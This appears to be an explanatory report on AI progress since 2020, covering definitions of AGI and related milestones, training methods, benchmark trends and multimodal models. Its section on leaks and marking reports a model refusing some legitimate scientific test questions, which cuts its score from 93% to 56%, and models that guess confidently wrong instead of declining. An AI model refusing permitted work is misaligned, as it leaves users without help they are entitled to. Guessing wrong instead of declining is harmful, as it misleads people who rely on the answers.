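# AI Progress Since 2020 and Whether AI Can Match Humans at All Work by the 2030s

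## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people otherwise do by thinking, such as reading, planning or recognising a face. Since 2020 the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models, have gone from continuing a paragraph of text to writing working software and proving new theorems. Engineers also use such models to control robots. People have long speculated about whether AI could do all human work, mental and physical, as well as people do. Because of this progress, governments, firms and anyone choosing a career now have a practical reason to ask whether that could happen by the 2030s.

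Published answers differ by decades, and much of the difference comes from how the question is worded. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from US job descriptions. They project that, if recent trends hold, frontier models will complete most such tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The 2030 projection is compatible with either later date, because doing most text-based tasks adequately is a much lower bar than doing everything better and more cheaply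 than people. The gap of about 70 years between the answers for "every task" and "every occupation" is much harder to explain.

### What counts as doing all the work

Much paid work requires physical as well as mental skill, but many well-known definitions of advanced AI leave out physical tasks. Robotics also lags behind software, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. A forecast about AI matching the human mind may therefore imply very little about whether AI could do a plumber's job.

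Tasks also differ from jobs. A job is a bundle of tasks, plus deciding which to do next, remembering what happened last week and recovering when something goes wrong. A machine might beat people at each task, tested separately, and still be unable to do the job. That could justify some gap between the two survey dates, but hardly one of seventy years, since doing the whole job is arguably just one more task. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks, or that considering particular jobs first (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) changed their expectations.

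Finally, a machine that could do a job is different from a machine that does it. Hospitals have budgets, regulators take their time, and some customers want a person. A firm may also install a system that does the job worse than its staff did, because it costs less. How fast use spreads is a separate matter from what is technically possible, and the surveys tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". (Some may not have listened, which is another of the explanations that Grace and colleagues offer.)

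"By the 2030s" is also vague. It can mean by the start of 2030 or by the end of 2039, which are very different claims at the present pace of AI progress, so the sections below give exact years.

### The main definitions

The two survey terms come from a 2016 poll of machine-learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is achieved when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

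Definitions of HLMI vary. A separate survey from 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), defined it as machines collectively beating the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a much lower bar than "every task".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the better-known term but the vaguer one. Roughly, it means AI that performs at or above human level across a broad range of work. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten equally weighted abilities and deliberately leaves out motor skills. A third definition, from a forecasting panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's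 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, with a cap on cost.

| Term | Whom machines must match or beat, and at what | Physical work? | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers, at every task | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers, in every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |
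| AGI (OpenAI) | Humans, at most economically valuable work | Unstated | None |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult, in ten mental abilities | No | None |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | The 90th-percentile professional, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | At most five times the cost of human labour |

A hospital nurse spends part of each shift reading charts, lab results and notes from the night before, and part of it writing. The rest goes to caring for patients in person, which includes finding a vein, turning a patient who cannot turn himself, and noticing from the door that someone has gone grey.

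Suppose a program does a nurse's reading and writing better than nine nurses in ten, for a fraction of the wage, but has no body. It could still be AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which leaves out nursing because it is not a mainly non-physical occupation. It could also be AGI by OpenAI's definition, provided it beats people at most other valuable work. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues covers whether the program can learn a new ward's routines and remember them a month later, but not whether it can find a vein. The program would not qualify as HLMI or FAOL, because it cannot give injections.

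If the system also had a body and could do everything a nurse does, slightly better but at twice the cost, most people would say that AI could nurse. It would still fail HLMI and FAOL, solely because of its price. Working *as well as* people is therefore an easier standard than HLMI in that it sets no price limit, but a harder one than most versions of AGI in that it includes physical work. Machines that satisfy HLMI would already have matched people, so a date for HLMI is a latest date for parity. A date for AGI that covers only mental work doesn't settle when parity will arrive.

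AGI usually means a single system that can do every job, whereas HLMI and FAOL allow a different machine for each one, such as a surgical robot or a driving system.

Disputes over whether AGI has arrived depend on these differences. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man gave a definition or a test. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. *Definitional alignment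 before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the systems tested in 2025 do not meet the well-educated-adult standard, however strong they are in their best subjects, because it requires them to match such an adult across the whole range of abilities. GPT-5, for example, scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses a four-part definition of AGI that includes general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours criticizes this definition as too strict for anyone interested in remote office work, but also too lax, because it doesn't test whether a system can pursue a long project. Some forecasters now prefer narrower milestones. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a system could reach without being able to do physical work such as lifting a patient. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this milestone as roughly the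 point where a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones.

### How a modern model is made and used

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, describes the usual stages of building an AI model. Developers begin with a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units, and a vast collection of text, images and other data. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts pieces of that data, such as the next word in a passage. After each mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network gains broad knowledge, because predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook, for example, requires some knowledge of chemistry. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The total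 number of arithmetic operations is called the training compute.

A pretrained model is knowledgeable but not especially helpful. Developers refine it with further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards attempts that score well. The score can come from people who say which answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum comes out right. Tasks with a quick, objective check are called verifiable tasks. They suit reinforcement learning well because a computer can score thousands of attempts without human help. Nobody has an equally quick and objective way to check whether a nurse calmed a frightened patient. One of the main disagreements about the 2030s is how far skill learned on verifiable tasks carries over to the rest of human work.

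Models have also improved by using more computation when they answer. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle: what is dark, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it? A model that answered immediately said a sugar cube. A reasoning model considered a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle, compared them, and chose the coffee bean. More steps make each answer cost more, and they don't always help, because reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves without making progress.

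An agent is a model set up to act over many steps. Surrounding software gives it tools, such as a browser, a code editor, a file of notes or a robot body. The model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. Agents are the form of AI that comes closest to doing a human job, but a small early mistake can spoil hours of their later work.

Recent progress has come from all of these together. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisits his March 2025 forecast that pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at answering time and agent software would all keep producing gains through 2028. All four were still doing so as of October 2026.

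### Two pieces of arithmetic

Forecasters often describe growth by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over a time t. One common measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 21 hours at the slower pace and 64 hours at the faster one, so the revision roughly triples the forecast. Both results assume that the doubling time stays constant, which the formula does not establish.

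Some quantities cannot keep doubling. A success rate stops at 100%, and for these researchers often use the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p is the success rate at time t, t₀ is the moment when it passes 50%, and k sets the steepness. On a logistic curve, the odds of success, meaning successes per failure, grow with a constant doubling time. If a system starts with a 50% success rate, or odds of 1 to 1, and its odds double every year, its success rate goes from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The yearly gain shrinks from 17 percentage points to 3, even though the odds still double every year. So a score that flattens near the top is weak evidence of a slowdown. However, the last few failures take years to remove on this curve, and in some jobs those are the failures that matter.

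### From GPT-3 to December 2026

OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. It was little more than a pretrained model that continued whatever text a user typed. Given a few English words with their French equivalents, it would continue the list, which surprised researchers because nobody had trained it specifically to translate. It could write a passable short article or a few lines of code, but it also made up facts, made arithmetic mistakes and became incoherent in longer pieces. It could process only about 1,500 words at once, and it could not see an image, open a web page or run the code it wrote. Even in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, leading systems could not reliably pass licensing exams in law or medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

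Frontier models in December 2026 browse the web, operate ordinary computer programs, write and repair software, look for security flaws and take on professional assignments as agents. In tests described by the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra works out the goal and rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, usually in fewer moves than a typical person needs. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says a stronger, unreleased model generated the proposed proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. Models also help build their successors. Lifland and colleagues report that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of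 the speed-up.

Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI long before companies took up the term, is less impressed. He told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

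## Test scores of language models, 2020 to 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems on the same questions. Most benchmarks for language models resemble school exams. They are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and they give a continuous record of progress since 2020. Their weakness is that they saturate, meaning that top scores become so high that the benchmark no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Most saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), so researchers keep writing harder ones.

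### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option questions on subjects from history and genetics to international law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published it in 2020 and estimated that specialists would score about 90%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports later scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no system can legitimately score much above 93%, and small differences just below that ceiling may be noise.

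In 2021, the same researchers published MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model they tried got 6.9% of them right. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 94.8% in 2024.

Rein, Hou and colleagues designed GPQA (2023) so that a web search would not be enough to answer its questions. Its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that two specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. PhD-level experts score 69.7%, according to *GPQA Diamond* (2026). GPT-4 scored about 39% in 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 96.0%. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026), which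 ranks models by an index of several tests, dropped GPQA Diamond from the index because the test had saturated.

SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects, which makes it closer to a job than to an exam. For each task, a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, succeeded on about 2% of the tasks. Most developers later switched to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked. A June table from R&D World (2026), which draws on the developers' own documents, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

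Humanity's Last Exam, from early 2025, has questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The organisers first tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. This partly explains why the best model of early 2025 scored only 13.4%, and it makes the models of that time look worse than they were. By April 2026 the top score was 44.7%, and in June Mythos 5 reached 59.0% without tools. With tools, Claude Fable 5.1 was at 65.0% in September and GPT-6 Astra was at 57.2%. Of the five tests, this is the only one on which scores can still rise substantially.

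| Benchmark | First top score | Human reference score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020, history) | About 90% (estimate for specialists) | 90.2% (2025) |
| MATH | 6.9% (2021, history) | 40% (PhD student), 90% (olympiad medallist) | 94.8% (2024, history) |
| GPQA Diamond | About 39% (2023, history) | 69.7% (PhD-level experts) | 96.0% (September 2026) |
| SWE-bench | About 2% (2023, history; original version) | None | 95.5% (June 2026; Verified version) |
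| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | None | 65.0% (September 2026; with tools) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Under 2% (2024, history) | None; a typical problem takes a specialist hours | 94% (September 2026; corrected version) |

Scores marked as history come from models that are far from the frontier today. Half the tests have no human score, and the human scores on the rest come from very different groups of people, so they need careful interpretation. Models passed the expert score on GPQA Diamond in 2024, but that did not mean they could do a chemist's job.

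### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, designed FrontierMath to last. Mathematicians wrote and vetted several hundred original problems, all but twelve of which are private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A model may reason at length and run its own code. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, and a computer marks the answer right or wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* explains that Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level and that Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

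When Glazer and colleagues introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, every model solved less than 2% of the problems. Early in 2025, Epoch AI measured 11% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Todd notes that the top score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, years earlier than he had forecast. Scores on Tier 4 rose even faster. In Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on tests from late 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in a single run. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which is equivalent to missing one of the 41 private problems.

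The 40% and 94% scores are not fully comparable. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June Epoch released a corrected version, with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

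As a rough calculation, if a third of the old problems were unsound and no model ever got credit for them, a model that scored 40% overall was solving about 60% of the sound ones. Its odds of solving a sound problem were 1.5 to 1, compared with about 16 to 1 at a score of 94%. That is roughly a tenfold improvement in nine months, whereas the uncorrected scores imply more than twentyfold. The errors in the old version therefore probably make the rise look faster than it was, but they can't explain most of it.

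There is also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them. For Tier 4, it could see 28 of the original 48 problems.

If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems that the company can see. But GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of those were among the 20 that Epoch had held back. This check covers only one model and a small number of solved problems. Anthropic has no such access, and its Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on Tier 4, which is stronger evidence that the progress is real even if OpenAI's exact scores are slightly inflated.

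### One scale for tests of different difficulty

No single test covers the whole period. GPT-3 would score close to zero on FrontierMath, and current models would all get nearly full marks on MMLU if it had no faulty questions. Researchers who want a long trend have to combine results from different tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models that took different tests, using a method that educational testers use for pupils who sat different exams. Suppose one model takes tests A and B, and another takes B and C. Their results on B show which model is stronger and by how much, which makes it possible to work out how hard A is compared with C. With enough overlaps, the method can estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test at once. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores and no data on release dates or training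 compute.

The formula is the logistic curve again, with ability in place of time:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the test's slope, which sets how quickly scores change as ability rises. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Adding the same number to every C and every D would not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

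Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. GPT-5, at 150, is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying this gap by each test's slope and applying the formula gives GPT-5 an expected score of 72% on a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but only 59% on WeirdML, a programming test with a slope of 0.08.

The slope also determines how long a test stays useful. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on the puzzles and about 35 on WeirdML. The puzzles are poor at distinguishing between models whose ECI is far above the puzzles' difficulty. A model at 164 should score 98.0%, and one at 166 should score 98.7%.

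The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, Epoch AI found, though it warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found that reasoning models have raised the best score by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A rise from 20% to 80% on the puzzle test would take more than two years at 6 index points a year, but takes less than one at 14. This largely explains why recent benchmarks have saturated so fast.

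Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more strictly, by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later results. The ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests showed strong evidence of a speed-up. The best fit for these three was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, followed a single straight line, although there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

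On WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that developers have not focused on in recent training. The three measures on which progress sped up draw mostly on verifiable tasks in programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much, which seriously limits extrapolation from the index to all human work.

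A single number for ability is also a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. People fit the scale much worse than models do. Most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on questions like those in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No point on the scale can therefore represent "human level", so the ECI can show that progress has sped up but not how far models are from matching people.

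### From test questions to open problems

The answer to every exam question is already known. Todd writes that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems of that kind and having new insights. In mathematics, models went from one to the other during 2026.

Some of the new results improve on years of human work. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240. In September, OpenAI published a proof, found with GPT-6 Astra's help, that lowers it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps, in a term that nobody had improved for more than 80 years.

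On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these problems, which mathematicians had left unanswered.

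On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with Claude and guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

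The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A version of only 76,000 lines followed five days after the release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, November 2026) reports that outside computer checks confirmed both versions and a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis.

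Two of the main objections to benchmarks do not apply to results like these. No answer key existed for a model to memorise, and mathematicians have studied the statement for over a century, so they would have found any fault in it. The results also rule out the view that language models can only recombine solutions that people have already found. But a formal proof is about as verifiable as a task can be, and very little other work is as easy to check, so the Riemann proof is excellent evidence about the most difficult thinking AI can do but much weaker evidence about the range of jobs it can do.

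### Leaks, marking and reliability

A model learns from a large part of the public internet, which may include a test's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can make a test of reasoning measure memory instead. OpenAI worried that it might have affected scores on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on a new version that used only flaws from the previous three months. The score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

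Memorization may explain part of those drops, but newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Anyone who saw only the first pair of scores would have badly overestimated how both models would do on new material. Astra still scored higher than Sol, so contaminated tests may be more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how capable they are.

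Developers can also train towards particular tests without seeing the questions. Epoch AI cites some evidence that this is more common with open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the ECI may understate how far these models trail the best closed ones. Developers may publish only their most flattering results too. Epoch tries to limit this problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

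The usual remedy for leaks is to keep the questions secret or write new ones. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in September 2026, it added a private test of office projects and gave more weight to private questions overall. But outsiders cannot correct errors in questions they cannot see, and FrontierMath's errors lasted about a year and a half. Epoch AI has since started an initiative to audit benchmarks, according to its October 2026 newsletter.

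Scores also depend on how the test is run. OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and Epoch could not tell exactly what produced the higher ones. Safety rules can affect scores as much. Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions that might help someone do harm. It scored 93% on GPQA Diamond when testers passed these questions to another Anthropic model, as they did by default. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the score dropped to 56% when the testing firm Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The 93% is closer to what the technology can do, but a chemist paying for Fable 5 alone would get results closer to the 56%.

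Benchmarks favour work that is well defined, self-contained and easy to mark, and private questions and careful set-ups do not correct this. Timothy Lee points out that in real workplaces tasks depend on other tasks and on other people, goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. He expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones they care about. There is already some sign of this gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried out six models on its own staff's work and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI.

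An average score can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 new prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. It groups the prompts into families of four close variants and runs each prompt several times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

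The researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once, and whose failures would look absurd to a person, so these prompts are not a fair sample of easy questions. The result is still relevant to work, because an employer who automates a simple step usually needs it to succeed every time. The remaining failures look more like inconsistency than inability, because the top five models solved something in every family when given several chances.

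Most benchmarks also reward guessing. On FrontierMath, a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero, so a model loses no points by guessing. At work, guessing can do much more harm than asking, as when a nurse is unsure of a dose. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that allows them to decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

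The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. For example, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and 59% of the rest wrongly would be wrong on 5.9% of all questions. A model that answers only half correctly and 11% of the rest wrongly would be wrong on 5.5%. These overall error rates are almost the same, but the first model is much less likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly. The low rates for Google's models suggest that developers can change this tendency.

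## Models that handle images, sound, video and computer screens

Most jobs involve much more than text, which makes up most of the tests described so far. Office workers spend much of the day looking at screens designed for human eyes, and all physical work needs perception, as when a plumber looks for a leak or a nurse looks for a vein. If models could not see or hear, they could do only a small range of jobs, however well they reasoned.

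### How one model takes in different kinds of data

Software prepares text for a language model by cutting it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replacing each token with a list of numbers called a vector. The network then processes the sequence of vectors. Anything else that software can turn into vectors of the same length can join that sequence.

Models commonly process an image by cutting it into small square patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a table of learned weights to get a vector the same length as a word's, then adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. An image 224 pixels square becomes 196 patches, so it takes up about as much of the model's input as a long paragraph. For sound, software splits the recording into short windows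 and measures the strength of each pitch in each window. Video is usually processed as a series of still images. Google's open model Gemma 4, for example, processes video "as sequences of frames", according to Hugging Face.

The network learns which visual patterns go with which words by training on pictures that appear alongside text. It can then take in a photograph and a question about it as one sequence, and answer as it would any other question.

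This method can lose fine detail when it turns a patch into a vector, and it misses anything that happens between two frames. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model that accepts up to three hours of video, which is 10,800 frames at one frame per second.

### How models generate pictures

Most image and video generators use diffusion, the gradual removal of noise. To train one, developers take a real picture and mix in random speckle. If x₀ is the original picture and ε is the noise, the mixture at step t is

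x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here a_t falls from almost 1 at the first step, when the picture is nearly clean, to almost 0 at the last, when only noise is left. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the picture's caption, and learns to estimate the noise. The developers added the noise themselves, so they know the right answer and can use any captioned picture for training.

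To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, given the user's caption, and the program removes a little of the estimated noise. It repeats this, often dozens of times, and broad shapes emerge before details. For video, the network cleans a whole block of frames together, which helps keep a face or a cup the same from one moment to the next. This training favours pictures that look plausible, but it includes no separate check that a ball falls at the right speed or that a label is spelled correctly.

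### From CLIP to video with sound

OpenAI announced two influential systems in January 2021. One of them, CLIP, paired a network for images with a network for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet to give each picture a vector (a list of numbers) close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. Earlier image classifiers had needed many labelled examples of every category, but a CLIP user could classify a photo by writing a few possible descriptions and seeing which one was closest to it.

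The other system, DALL-E, drew pictures from captions such as "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". It was related to GPT-3 and produced an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces words. In 2022, DALL-E 2 combined CLIP with diffusion and produced much sharper pictures.

Neither system could discuss a picture. Chat models gained that ability in 2023, when OpenAI let ChatGPT users upload images and ask GPT-4 about a chart, a rash or a broken bicycle. In 2024, GPT-4o processed text, images and sound in one network. Earlier voice assistants had transcribed speech, passed the text to a language model and read out the reply, which lost the speaker's tone of voice. GPT-4o typically replied in about a third of a second, fast enough for ordinary conversation.

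OpenAI's Sora, previewed in February 2024, made silent video clips up to a minute long. Google's Veo 3 added matching speech and sound effects in May 2025. After a day of voting, Veo 3 ranked first in a public ranking of video generators by Artificial Analysis (2025), significantly ahead of its predecessor.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini* lists the company's late-2026 models, including Omni, advertised as able to "create anything from anything", Genie, which generates worlds that users can explore, and models that control robots. Making a picture look good is still easier than making it accurate. K-Dense's *Benchmarking Google's Omni Flash for Scientific Video* tested 35 cases and found stunning picture quality but unreliable text, physics and facts. Such faults matter more to a textbook publisher than to an advertiser, and some may be gone because Google has updated Omni since its first release.

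### Questions about pictures and lectures

MMMU, a benchmark from late 2023, has about 11,500 university-level questions with images such as circuit diagrams, medical scans and sheet music. GPT-4 scored about 56%. Final-year students, working in their own subjects with textbooks, scored between 76% and 89%. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.0% in 2025, around the middle of the students' range.

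That score overstates how well the model understands images, because models could answer some of the questions without the picture. MMMU-Pro removes such questions and offers up to ten options instead of four. Scores on this harder version were lower at first but soon rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0%, according to Google figures transcribed by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. Gemini 3 Pro reached 81.0% in November 2025, and Skila AI reports 81.2% for GPT-5.4 in 2026.

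Video-MMMU measures what a model learns from a recorded lecture. People score about 74%. The best model scored about 66% when the test appeared in early 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.6% later that year. Lectures have slides and a speaker who explains what matters, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a model would understand what it sees on a hospital ward or a building site, where nobody explains what matters.

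| Benchmark | First top score | Human reference score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | About 56% (2023, history) | 76% to 89% (final-year students) | About 82% (2025, history) |
| Video-MMMU | About 66% (early 2025, history) | About 74% | 83.6% (2025, history) |
| OSWorld | 12.2% (2024, history) | 72.4% | 86.0% (August 2026; Verified version, single model) |
| OSWorld 2.0, whole workflows | 20.6% (June 2026) | None | 32.0% (by November 2026) |

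### Operating a computer by its screen

A model that can use a screen can, in principle, use any program that a person can. It receives a screenshot, chooses a click or some keystrokes, and receives the next screenshot. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 369 tasks in real programs, from web browsers to image editors, and checked each result with a script. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12.24%. The models often clicked in the wrong place, repeated themselves or got stuck when an unexpected window opened.

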